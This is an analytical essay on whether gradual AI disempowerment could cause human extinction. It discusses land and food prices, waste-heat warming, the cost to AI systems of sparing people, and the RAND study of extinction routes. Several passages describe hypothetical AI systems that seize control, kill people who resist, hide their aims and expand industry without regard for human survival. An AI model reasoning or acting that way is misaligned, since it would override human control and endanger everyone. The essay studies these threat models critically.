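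Critch and Tsimerman offer this scenario as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast, so it would be unfair to judge it by its dates. For the scenario to happen, people must grant robots the vote, or something equivalent, in enough countries that humans can't protect farming anywhere important. The robots must then use their votes and money without much concern for human survival, even though companies designed them to be patient and friendly listeners. Farming must also become unprofitable while billions of hungry people are still trying to buy food, which means those people have already lost nearly all their money.

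The killing of protesters also makes the scenario less accidental than its label suggests. Nobody plans to exterminate humanity, but machines deliberately kill people who try to regain control. Without these killings, hungry crowds might walk onto the solar farms and start planting. Any version in which a large and desperate population starves next to usable land seems to require force, or at least a credible threat of it.

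### Who would still be alive?

Critch and Tsimerman introduce their scenario as one in which all humans die, but it ends with the deaths of "most remaining humans". High food prices can starve people who buy their food, but not a family that grows its own on land nobody rents out, a fishing village that lives mainly on its catch, or a group of forest hunters. Such people could lose medicine, metal tools and fuel if the world economy stopped supplying them, and many might die, but people lived without modern versions of these things for most of human history.

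Loss of land would kill everyone only if the machine economy took or ruined nearly every place where a small group could live. A million survivors farming 0.2 hectares each would need 2,000 square kilometres, an area smaller than Luxembourg, and ten thousand would need 20 square kilometres. Many isolated groups also live on steep, frozen, flooded or otherwise inconvenient land, which industry has little reason to use while better sites remain.

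Remoteness protects people only if the machine economy stops, or at least slows down, before it fills the planet. An economy that used 1% of Earth's land and doubled its area every year would reach 100% in under seven years, taking the last half in the final year. Living somewhere remote would then delay the danger only briefly. As other people died, land wouldn't necessarily become cheaper for the survivors, as it would in an ordinary market with fewer buyers. If machines set the price, it would stay high however few humans were left.

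The last groups would also have to leave their land or die on it. They pay no rent, so higher rents could not force them out. Someone would have to seize the land, fence off the water, or build over them. People would resist, and their deaths would then result from conquest rather than from starvation as a side effect, even if the builders saw it as clearing a site. Industrial expansion could do this if AI systems had full power and no motive to spare anyone. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt expects extinction under those conditions, though he adds that keeping people alive would take extremely few resources.

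### The human fragility argument

Poison and heat can harm even people who never buy anything. Critch and Krueger (2020) observe in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that human bodies need much more specific conditions than machines do. People need oxygen, liquid water, food they can digest, air and water without too much poison, and suitable ranges of temperature, air pressure and radiation. Machines already work on the sea floor, in space and on Mars, where people could survive only inside equipment that recreates the conditions they need.

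Critch and Krueger then consider what they call prepotent AI, which transforms Earth on a global scale in a way that humans can't stop or reverse. Many kinds of change, if they kept accumulating, would eventually remove something humans need to survive. Any particular route to disaster may be unlikely, but there are many of them. They conclude that deploying a prepotent system without any effort to make it safe for people would probably kill everyone, just as a planet picked at random would probably be uninhabitable.

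Small risks to the seven conditions just listed (oxygen, water, food, temperature, pressure, radiation and freedom from poison) can add up to a large one. If an uncontrolled transformation had a 10% chance of breaking each condition, independently of the others, the chance that all seven survived would be 0.9⁷, or about 48%, leaving a 52% chance of losing at least one. The 10% is invented, and the conditions aren't independent, since an industry that poisons rivers is likely to damage farmland too. If failures cluster like this, the chance of at least one is lower than 52%, but several may happen together.

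The comparison with a random planet is the weakest part of the argument. A machine economy would start on the present Earth, with equipment that people designed for present temperatures and air, so the conditions it produced wouldn't be random. Many possible states of the planet would take enormous effort to reach and would benefit neither humans nor machines. A large change in air pressure, for instance, is hard to imagine as a by-product of mining or computing. The argument is more convincing for changes that growing industry causes anyway, such as heat, toxic waste and the loss of living things that people eat.

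Critch and Krueger say the danger depends on how much coordinated effort goes into making such systems safe. They don't claim that survival is impossible, and they leave open how much effort would be enough. They cite theoretical work arguing that tightly connected complex systems should be expected to fail, and other research showing that well-managed organisations can run hazardous systems for decades without an incident. Decades may not be long enough, because the protection would have to last as long as the machines remained in control.

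They also separate cases in which extinction has become unavoidable from cases in which people could prevent it at every point but don't. Gradual disempowerment might involve both. For years, governments might be able to limit pollution or close factories but fail to agree to do it. Later, they might agree but no longer have the power.

### How much heat could a machine economy produce?

Heat is a good test of the fragility argument because nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat, and the physics is simple enough for a short calculation. The warming from this heat is separate from the greenhouse effect and would continue even if power stations emitted no carbon dioxide.

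Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a basic energy balance, in which the Earth's surface warms until the planet sends as much energy back to space as it takes in. Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, or roughly 120,000 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts). People used about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy in 2022, an average of about 20 terawatts. Spread over the planet, that is around 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the extra greenhouse effect that people have caused.

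A warm surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If waste heat adds a fraction *q* to the sunlight that Earth absorbs, the warming is therefore

ΔT = T₀ × [(1 + *q*)^¼ − 1],

where T₀ is the present average surface temperature, about 288 kelvin or 15°C. For *q* = 1%, this gives 288 × (1.01^¼ − 1), or about 0.7°C.

One per cent of absorbed sunlight is 1,200 terawatts, 60 times present energy use. If energy use grew 2.3% a year, or about tenfold per century, it would reach that level in ln 60 ÷ ln 1.023 = 180 years. If it doubled every year, it would take log₂ 60 = 5.9 years. The table extends the calculation to larger amounts of heat.

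| Added heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Power in terawatts | Warming | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,200 | 0.7°C | 180 | 5.9 |
| 10% | 12,000 | 7°C | 281 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 60,000 | 31°C | 352 | 11.6 |
| 100% | 120,000 | 54°C | 383 | 12.6 |

At 1%, the extra heat would be a little smaller than today's extra greenhouse effect. That would be a serious climate problem, but nowhere near enough to kill everyone. At 50%, the average surface temperature would be around 46°C. Going from 1% to 50% would take 172 years at 2.3% annual growth, which is plenty of time to respond, but less than six years at yearly doubling.

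The formula probably gives too little warming. It keeps the atmosphere fixed, but warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. Balbi and Lingam compared the formula with published climate simulations for heavily industrialised regions. The formula gave 0.36°C and the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54°C. The gap could be much wider for the larger amounts in the table. But the times would change less than the temperatures, because with exponential growth even a twofold error in heat shifts the date by only one doubling time. Balbi and Lingam find that energy use growing at about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years.

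The growth rates matter far more, and nobody knows what they would be. Yearly doubling would be far faster than any economy has grown so far, but much slower than the fastest scenario in Critch's 2021 post, where each automated factory produces five more a day until it runs out of resources. No such factory exists, and real ones would need mines, transport and power that also take time to build.

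### Why solar power adds less heat

Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, so all of it adds heat to the planet's surface. By contrast, most of the sunlight that hits a solar panel would have warmed the ground anyway. The panel turns some of it into electricity, which becomes heat after powering a motor or a computer chip.

Solar panels usually add some heat because they are darker than what they cover. Suppose that 100 units of sunlight fall on ground that reflects 30 and absorbs 70. A panel that reflects only 10 absorbs 90, so it adds 20 units of heat. If it also produces 20 units of electricity, it adds one unit of heat for each unit of electricity. A nuclear power station that turned a third of its heat into electricity would add 60 units of heat to produce the same 20. By this reckoning, solar power adds no heat on ground that is already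 as dark as the panel.

But producing 1,200 terawatts from solar power, at the 100 kilowatts per hectare assumed earlier, would take 120 million square kilometres of panels, about four-fifths of all the land on Earth. A machine economy that ran on sunlight would therefore compete with people for land well before it overheated them, unless it put its panels at sea or in space. One that ran on fusion could leave farmland alone for much longer, but it would heat the planet. If growth on Earth were unlimited, the choice of energy source would change which danger came first, but at least one would remain.

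### Could heat or poison reach the last survivors?

A subsistence farmer can avoid the land market, but she breathes the same air as everyone else. Some environmental damage is local. Drinking water can run out in one valley but not in the next, and toxic waste is usually worst near its source. But the atmosphere mixes oxygen around the world, so losing it would kill everyone without a sealed shelter. Because the atmosphere holds so much oxygen, Critch's mention of it implies a far larger transformation than his mention of farmland.

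Even extreme global warming would leave some places cooler than others. Parts of the Antarctic coast now average around −10°C, so 31°C of global warming could bring them to a comfortable temperature. People would need to get there, find or make soil, and grow food through months of darkness, and most isolated groups today have no way to travel that far. But a few thousand people with ships and supplies might survive there for a while. To kill them too, the heat would have to keep rising, or something else would have to destroy their food.

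Sealed habitats could protect people in almost any environment, as submarines and space stations already do for short periods, but they need energy, spare parts and constant maintenance. People who can still do that maintenance haven't entirely lost the ability to look after themselves. If machines do it instead, the survivors live only because whoever controls the machines chooses to keep them alive.

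Growth might also end before it becomes lethal, because heat causes problems for machines too. Computers need cooling, and any engine that runs on a temperature difference becomes less efficient as its surroundings warm up. A machine economy might therefore slow down or expand into space, and Balbi and Lingam consider both as possible paths for technological civilisations. But electronics can work at temperatures that would kill a person in hours, so either change could come too late to help people.

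If the machine economy grew until Earth was too hot for people, most would probably starve or die in conflicts over land before the heat killed them. The changing climate would then threaten those who had never relied on buying food. Extinction would require the machine economy to keep expanding on Earth after billions of people had died. It would also require that, over the years or centuries this took, no human or AI with the power to stop it set aside and maintained even a small habitable refuge.

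## Would anyone keep powerless people alive?

A refuge of 20 square kilometres, enough to feed ten thousand people, would cover roughly one seven-millionth of Earth's land. A little goodwill from one owner, one government or one AI system might therefore save the species. The amount needed depends first on whether people still own and govern anything.

### While people still own the machines

In the hopeful version, AI gradually takes over the work and people live off the profits. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren (2024) describes humanity as a rentier class in this scenario, and thinks this may be the closest thing to a good outcome from a purely human point of view. But Beren doesn't expect it to happen by default in a competitive AI economy, even if people own the capital at the start.

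Humanity could survive even if owners weren't generous, because the owners are human too. If a thousand families owned every factory and farm and let everyone else starve, those families would still survive. Inequality alone therefore can't cause extinction, however extreme it gets. For humanity to die out, the owners would also have to lose their property or stop caring whether humanity continued after them.

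Inequality does affect how many people live. Trammell argues in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that under full automation, a global, steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality, unless the rich became far more philanthropic than they have ever been. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, importing capital and know-how that make their workers more productive. A country with no AI industry and no valuable workers would have little to tax, and its people would depend on transfers from abroad.

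Such transfers could be cheap. Keeping 8.2 billion people alive at $1,000 each a year would cost $8.2 trillion, or about 7.5% of a world output of $110 trillion. If output doubled ten times and the price of subsistence stayed the same, the share would fall to 0.007%. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* expects even a gift equivalent to $500,000 for every person on Earth to become affordable fairly soon if the economy doubles within months. The essay also warns that powerful people would have less incentive to care about everyone else, and that even material comfort could be in doubt if the transition disempowered much of the world.

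### Would the transfers last?

A government that no longer needs its citizens' work might still feed them, but Duvenaud expects the politics to turn nasty. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagines people whose only income is a universal basic income. The only way for them to get richer is to campaign for a bigger payment, so many become full-time activists. Governments that tolerate this lurch from one campaign to the next, while those that restrict civil liberties have an easier time. If the total payment is fixed, he tells Rob Wiblin, the recipients are like baby birds cheeping for the same food, and each has a reason to want the others silenced. (He grants that they might instead persuade the government to pay everyone more.)

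This is a good reason to worry about repression but a weaker reason to expect starvation. A state that wants to prevent unrest may find feeding its citizens cheaper than fighting them, especially if food costs a tiny fraction of its income.

Competition could make it more expensive to keep powerless people alive. Take two countries of equal size whose economies double every year if they reinvest everything. One does so, while the other spends 7.5% of its output on keeping its people alive, and its growth slows in proportion. If that spending stays fixed as the economy grows, its share of output falls to about 3.75% after one doubling, then 1.9%, and so on, and the lost growth adds up to about 15% of one doubling. The generous country ends up permanently about 10% smaller than its rival, which is probably tolerable. But if the cost of subsistence rises as fast as the economy, the share stays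 at 7.5%, and the generous country is half its rival's size after about 13 years.

So generosity is a severe competitive disadvantage only when food, land or energy becomes more expensive along with everything else. As in the earlier rent example, much depends on whether machines bid for the things people need.

People could also resist. One reply to Critch is that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's economic and political power. On this view, there would be plenty of will to prevent extinction, but people might not agree that it was coming or on which policies would stop it. AI systems that forecast well and tell the truth could help with both problems, and a slow decline would leave years to use them.

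Duvenaud considers such advice the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts it would be enough. Before the First World War, he says, people could see a disaster coming, and their efforts to avoid it helped cause it. Governments might also keep the best AI systems for themselves and give the public weaker versions that refuse to help organise an effective protest. For these reasons, people might fail to protect their standard of living or their rights. Extinction would be a much larger failure, because a single powerful government or wealthy group could prevent it by keeping some people safe.

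### People who accept extinction

Some owners might not want humanity to continue. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch uses "successionism" to mean expecting humans to die out within the lifetimes of people now alive, and accepting it.

He describes six attitudes that can lead there. Two require no opinion about humanity. An egoist, or someone loyal only to a tribe, may use powerful machines for private ends and ignore the damage, and a shortsighted person may fixate on a more immediate goal. Misanthropes think humanity deserves punishment, perhaps for what it has done to other species. Some transhumanists, who want technology to transform the human condition, would sacrifice humanity to get the future they hope for. The last two attitudes involve affection for AI. People in romantic relationships with AI systems may find it beautiful to give way to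 a loved one, and people who regard AI systems as humanity's children may see replacement as the normal succession of generations. People with different motives can work together without stating those motives.

Based on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, Critch believes that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are okay with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. His evidence is anecdotal, and the people who discuss human extinction with him may not be typical of the field. Someone who says that humanity doesn't deserve to survive may also act quite differently when making a decision.

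Critch also expects 1–10% of people to tolerate the dehumanization of the economy, and to gain power by doing so until they too are dead. Even a small minority could become dominant if its capital grew faster than everyone else's. If successionists own 5% of the world's capital, and their capital grows 12% a year while everyone else's grows 10%, they will own more than everyone else combined after about 160 years. With growth rates of 60% and 50%, it takes about 46 years.

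Even after successionists overtake them, the other owners in both examples are far richer than they are now, and they can spend some of that wealth on staying alive. Successionists would endanger them only by attacking them, taking their land, changing the laws that protect it, or polluting shared air and water. A 5% minority seems more capable of causing serious pollution than of doing the rest.

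### When human life looks wasteful

Duvenaud describes another way people might lose their protection, even if nobody dislikes them. He expects the average person to do well at first, possibly for a long time, because most goods and services become cheaper while the machine economy still has room to grow. The danger comes later, when that economy has doubled enough times that land, power or some other basic resource becomes scarce again.

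By then, he tells Wiblin, a group of 10 or 100 people might live in great luxury on an acre. If the same acre could run millions of virtual beings, the government, or whoever runs the economy, might come to see keeping these "legacy humans" as "criminally decadent". In the 80,000 Hours transcript, he adds that it might effectively become illegal to campaign for policies that favour humans, because people would consider such policies speciesist (prejudiced in favour of one's own species).

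On a crowded Earth, humanity would use a noticeable share of resources. At 0.2 hectares each, 8.2 billion people need about 16 million square kilometres of cropland, or 11% of all land. Removing all but ten thousand people would free nearly all of that cropland, so anyone who put even a little value on the survival of the species would leave at least that many alive.

Someone who counted happy minds per acre might not stop before the last acre, because it could hold as many virtual beings as the first. Duvenaud's argument therefore leads to extinction only if the people or machines in charge give no special weight to humanity's continued existence and ignore any rights the remaining people have. He acknowledges that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't keep some small rent forever. As far as he knows, even the aristocrats he uses as a warning ended up only a little poorer in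 absolute terms.

### What it would cost AI systems to spare people

If AI systems hold all the power, no human owners remain to look after themselves, and human survival depends on the systems' goals. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates what the systems would have to give up to spare people. He is writing about AI systems that seize power, and explicitly excludes power they acquire through payment or trade with humans in deals they largely keep. But most of his reasoning also applies to systems that gained power gradually.

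The main drawback of keeping people alive is delay, because AI systems that wanted to expand as fast as possible would have to be more careful on Earth. Greenblatt thinks this would probably slow them down by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Since the resources they could eventually reach in space are so vast, he estimates that they would lose well under a billionth of the total.

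The loss is small because the universe changes slowly. As it expands, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach, so starting later leaves fewer to use. Suppose, for illustration, that everything within reach disappeared at a steady rate over ten billion years. That is 120 billion months, so waiting one month would lose about one part in 120 billion of the resources.

Greenblatt thinks that even preserving Earth's environment would probably take less than a billionth of the available resources. Scanning people's brains and running them as software might take only a trillionth. An AI system with a very slight preference for keeping people alive might therefore boil the oceans and keep a few people in a shelter, which would be a catastrophe but not extinction.

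Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, accepts a similarly low figure and denies that it helps. He imagines AI systems surrounding the Sun with solar collectors and asks what it would cost to leave a gap for Earth. Earth's share of the Sun's light is the area of its disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as its orbit:

πR² ÷ 4πd² = (6,371 ÷ (2 × 149,600,000))² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

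where R is Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, both in kilometres. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77. Arnault would say no. Being able to afford something easily is no reason to do it.

Yudkowsky is right about that, but his example exaggerates how unlikely a gift would be. Billions of people would like $77 from Arnault, and giving it to 8 billion of them would cost about $617 billion, more than three times his fortune. AI systems would face only one such request, from humanity as a whole. Rich people do give money to causes they care about, so a gift from AI systems would depend on whether they cared about humanity.

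### Where a motive might come from

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares expects that an AI completely indifferent to people would use the energy in living things as well as the energy in the Sun, since it could have both. In his view, it would also have a reason to get rid of people, who had built one superintelligence and might build a rival. He compares people to horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the invention of the car and which survive because some humans like them.

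The horse comparison supports a collapse in human numbers better than it supports extinction, since even a little human affection has kept horses from dying out. The argument about rivals is stronger, but a commenter replies that AI systems could station several superintelligent police officers beside every human using very few resources.

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, wrote the fullest reply in the same discussion. He thinks an AI system would gain roughly a billionth to a trillionth of its resources by killing humans, so even a slight preference about humans, in either direction, would outweigh that gain. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend much more than that on helping strangers they mostly don't care about, protecting the environment, and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. Preferences form messily, and he sees many ways an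 AI system might come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. He knows of no plausible theory of AI psychology that would justify confidence that it wouldn't care at all.

Soares thinks that making AI care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable and reflects on its values, would be almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole. A reader of Greenblatt's notes similarly objects that if developers had managed to give AI systems real concern for people, the systems probably wouldn't have taken over. This objection is weaker if AI systems gain power slowly, as companies and governments keep handing it to them, because even fairly well aligned systems could end up in charge that way.

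Greenblatt's other possible motive is trade. AI systems might meet aliens who would give them something in return for living humans, or they might engage in acausal trade, in which parties who never meet do each other favours because each can predict what the other would do. The reader doubts that enough aliens would insist on humans in particular rather than accept a trillion other happy beings. Soares finds it plausible that AI systems would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but a stored brain state is not a living human. It seems unwise to rely much on either kind of trade, since nobody has observed one.

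### Caring in the wrong way

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI that cared slightly about humans might not care in the way people hope. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that many people who want to conserve nature would still like to change it, and might get rid of agonising parasites if they could. An AI that liked having humans around might likewise want to change them.

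Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that picks up a desire for free people to get what they want, and spends a billionth of the universe on it. The AI might grant any wish at all, in which case humanity would end the first time someone wished for that. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might turn people into software and abandon them on a computer in space. Yudkowsky and Soares say that these are illustrations, not forecasts, and that they don't really expect AI systems to acquire even this desire.

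This is quite a convincing argument that humanity wouldn't get a good future, but a less convincing one for extinction, because people survive in several of the examples. In a society stuck with the morals of the 2020s, for instance, people might be unhappy but would still be alive. An AI system's caring would fail to prevent extinction only if it could be satisfied by something other than living humans, such as edited descendants, simulations or nematodes. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is easy to satisfy in this way. Christiano's examples suggest that caring about the actual creatures one has dealt with may be fairly ordinary. Neither side has much evidence, since the only minds of at least human ability that anyone has studied at length are human.

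### When a slight motive isn't enough

Greenblatt gives three exceptions to his argument. The first is impatience. An AI system that valued next year's results half as much as this year's would lose 5.6% of what it cared about by waiting a month. A very weak wish to keep people alive couldn't outweigh that loss. But such a system would also have less reason to attempt a slow takeover and more reason to accept a deal from humans.

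Another exception is that AI systems might care slightly about keeping people alive but never act on it. Human organisations are bad at pursuing small goals unrelated to their main business, even when those goals need few resources, partly because someone has to organise the work. A shipping company might like lighthouses, for example, and still never repair one. Greenblatt considers such neglect possible but unlikely for AI systems, since a massive industrial expansion might put them in a better position to pursue small goals.

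The third exception is competition. If several AI systems are in an industrial race and can't coordinate, each has to compare what it would lose by sparing people with what its rivals would gain. If two AI-run economies of equal size double every month, and one pauses for a month to avoid damaging Earth, its share of the total falls from half to a third. That is a loss of a sixth of everything, whereas a single AI system in sole control would lose less than a billionth from the same pause.

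Christiano considers conflict between powerful AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. An AI system can get a much larger share of resources by being a few days faster than the others, even though AI systems as a whole gain almost nothing from that speed. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI system might quickly gain a decisive advantage.

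That disagreement matters most for a takeover. On the slow route, people start out owning companies and running governments, and those who keep real control can protect at least themselves. Extinction would normally require AI systems to gain control of everything important. Since nobody seizes power along the way, that control would probably be split among many competing systems, in firms and states that already have rivals. Greenblatt's argument that keeping people alive would take few resources is weakest in this situation.

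Having many systems also helps in one respect, because only one of them needs to want people kept alive. If each of 20 had an independent 10% chance of wanting this, the chance that at least one did would be 88%. Even in a race, that system could build a refuge for ten thousand people using very little of its resources, provided it could stop the others from seizing the land. But it couldn't keep the air breathable or the planet cool on its own. If it slowed its own growth to protect the climate, it would fall behind, and the others would go on producing heat.

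The systems could solve this by agreeing to slow down together, since their shares would then stay the same. Each would need to trust that the others weren't secretly building faster, which human governments have often found difficult with weapons and emissions. AI systems might be better at checking on one another. If they weren't, the survivors would need a sealed habitat, and the system that cared about them would have to maintain and defend it as long as the race lasted.

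## Does the risk of extinction run mainly through other routes?

AI systems capable of replacing every worker could also replace weapons scientists and soldiers. This is a problem for the argument that people would slowly lose their farmland or overheat, because even if that slow route is possible, a war or an engineered disease could kill them long before then.

### The redundancy objection

A commenter on Critch's 2024 post about working in health care expected that, by the time machines could run an economy without people, technology would strongly favour attackers over defenders. The commenter thought that even if developers had more or less solved the problem of controlling AI, someone would use that technology, deliberately or by accident, in a way that killed everyone fairly quickly, so extinction would not require industrial dehumanization.

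Critch agreed about extinctions completed within a decade. But his post also covers extinctions that finish as late as 2050, in which the last people die years after their deaths become unavoidable. He thinks a gradual handover to machines could lead to extinction on that timescale even if nobody loses control of the first very capable systems.

This reply answers only part of the objection, because a longer period gives attackers more time as well as letting the machine economy expand further. If the chance of a fast extinction is *h* in every year, the chance that none has happened after *T* years is (1 − *h*)ᵀ. The rates below are invented.

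| Chance of fast extinction per year | None after 10 years | None after 25 years | None after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 98% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 78% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 28% | 0.6% |

If the yearly danger from other routes were 1%, a slow process that needed 25 years would usually have time to finish. At 5% it usually wouldn't, and a process that needed a century almost never would. So the objection works only if the yearly danger stays high.

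The fast event also has to kill everyone. A war that killed nine people in ten and destroyed most power stations would probably stop the machine economy too, and the survivors might then be safer from that economy than they were before the war.

Other commenters disagreed about how soon people might lose control. One thought that overseeing the next generations of AI might be technically easy, and that people could prevent an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) if it scared them enough. Another replied that people wouldn't be scared enough, since the leaders of the big AI companies are trying to bring one about. The slow route matters more if the first commenter is right, because humanity would then survive long enough to reach it.

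### Who intends the killing?

Critch and Tsimerman classify omnicides involving AI with a short decision tree. The first question is whether anyone intended to kill. If nobody did, the omnicide is unintentional. If somebody did, the category depends on whether that was a state, another institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or an AI system. Every case fits at least one of these five categories, and a case that fits several goes into the first.

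An omnicide counts as intentional even if those who caused it meant to kill only some people, as when a government starts a war to destroy an enemy and nearly everyone dies. Critch and Tsimerman compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who sets out to murder one person and kills a crowd has committed mass murder.

The order of the categories matters for mixed cases. If a terrorist group and its AI system both want everyone dead, the case counts under individuals, because that category comes before AI. Only cases in which no human had the relevant intention count under AI. A tally by category would therefore understate how often AI systems were trying to kill people.

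Critch and Tsimerman illustrate each category with a story. The last column of the table is not part of their taxonomy.

| Who intends to kill | What happens | Have people already lost influence? |
|---|---|---|
| No one | Machines take over work and farmland, and people starve | Yes |
| States | Robots make countries self-sufficient, so they trade less and fear one another more. Leaders give drone fleets fixed rules for retaliation, and one violation escalates into world war | Partly: leaders struggle to call the machines off |
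| Institutions | Self-sufficient robotics companies fight their own governments, and one releases a disease after making a vaccine for its staff | Partly: governments can't control the companies |
| Individuals | Groups that want humanity gone practise in simulated worlds and then attack | No |
| AI | AI systems take over the internet and many robots, win a war with human allies, and keep the survivors entertained. Once their economy no longer needs people, they use living things as raw material | Yes, well before the end |

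Most of these stories stop slightly short of extinction. The war between states kills "almost all humans", and the company's disease kills "most humans", which presumably leaves its vaccinated employees alive. The attack by individuals kills most or all people. Only the AI story clearly ends with everyone dead, and by then the AI systems have complete control and an economy that can run without people.

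That last story also doesn't fit either side of the redundancy objection very well. People survive a sudden seizure of power and a devastating war, but the machine economy eventually kills them.

### Killing as a way to win

An AI system might kill people just to stop them from resisting. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt treats this separately from deaths caused by industrial expansion and from cases in which an AI system actively wants people dead. He expects weaker AI systems to kill more people during a takeover, because a very powerful system could be confident of winning without much violence. A system that had won but wasn't yet fully in control might also kill people to make a rebellion less likely.

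Failed attempts could be deadly too. If many AI systems were acting against their developers' wishes, it would be more likely that at least one stood to gain from a pandemic or other disaster. But an AI system might need human allies for a while and spare people to keep them on its side.

An AI system's slight wish to keep people alive might be enough to save them during industrial expansion, but it would do little here, because a system that spared an army able to defeat it might lose everything. Greenblatt thinks only a much stronger motive would greatly reduce these deaths.

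Still, winning rarely requires killing everyone. A fishing village with no electricity is no threat to an AI system that controls the world's armies, so the system would run out of military reasons to kill while some people were still alive. Greenblatt therefore thinks a takeover is more likely to cause extinction through the industrial expansion that follows than through the fighting.

### How hard is it to kill everyone?

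*Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, lists nuclear weapons, engineered biology, environmental damage and AI among the human-made threats. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether AI could use threats like these to kill every human.

Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes its method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it by examining nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

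They judged nuclear extinction very unlikely. Even if an AI system could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and too spread out for the explosions to reach everyone. The resulting fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.

Pathogens worried the team more. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Reducing 8.2 billion people to 5,000 would mean killing about 99.99994% of them. The team thought a combination of pathogens might kill nearly everyone it infected, but communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger. Even if only one person in 100,000 avoided infection, 82,000 would survive, however lethal the disease was.

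Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone either, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. Vermeer's team concluded that a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report calls this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of the hypothesis. The report adds that AI's role is unclear. The researchers couldn't decide whether pathogens were likely to cause extinction, but they didn't rule it out.

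In all three scenarios, an AI system would need the goal of causing extinction and control over the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants. It would also have to persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing. Finally, it would have to keep working after the people who maintain it were gone, because it would still have to find and kill the survivors.

This last requirement is a problem for the redundancy objection. AI systems today depend on people to run power stations, replace broken chips and repair cooling systems. A system that killed most of those people too early would probably shut down before it reached the last villages. To finish the job it would need something like Critch's self-sufficient machine economy. A fast extinction might therefore have to wait for the slow route's first stage. (Long-lived gases are a possible exception, since they would go on warming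 the planet after the machines had stopped.)

The objection still holds in a weaker form. Once such an economy exists, an AI system with the goal of killing people could do so quickly, without waiting for the price of land to rise. The RAND findings make complete extinction seem less likely only for the period when machines still depend on people.

### What the RAND study leaves out

Examining one threat at a time makes extinction look harder to cause than it might be. The Sociable quotes the researchers' warning that a capable attacker might combine several methods, so that no single one would have to kill nearly everyone. A few thousand survivors may be enough to revive the species, but a later natural disaster, such as a flood or a bad harvest, could easily kill a group that small.

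The researchers also concluded that none of their three scenarios would plausibly cause extinction unless someone intended it. That is reasonable for the threats they studied, but it doesn't show that extinction has to be intentional, because their scenarios didn't include a machine economy that overheats the planet while making more machines.

The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that works on such threats, made a broader criticism in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, arguing that the researchers gave no reason why a far more capable AI would limit itself to three methods that people have already thought of. More importantly, conquerors don't usually take power by killing everyone. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, the attack killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered. An AI system might take control with similarly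 few deaths, and could then cause extinction by any means and as slowly as it liked.

A commenter replied that the Observatory should have given an example of a method that would work, and that taking control doesn't make nuclear weapons any more lethal. That is true of the weapons, but control could leave people unable to hide, move or fight back, which would make them much easier to wipe out. Most of the obstacles in the RAND study come from people doing those things. An AI system in full control would also have no need to act secretly.

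Rotterdam shows how easily an attacker can gain control, but it is a poor example of extinction. Most Dutch people survived the occupation because the occupiers wanted the country and its workers more than they wanted an empty country. AI systems might have no use for human workers, but the Observatory still shows only that control would make extinction possible.

### Can AI already help people make biological weapons?

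The best evidence about novices comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading mid-2025 AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together imitated the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

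On the trial's main measure, completing the three central tasks, four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a fairly large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

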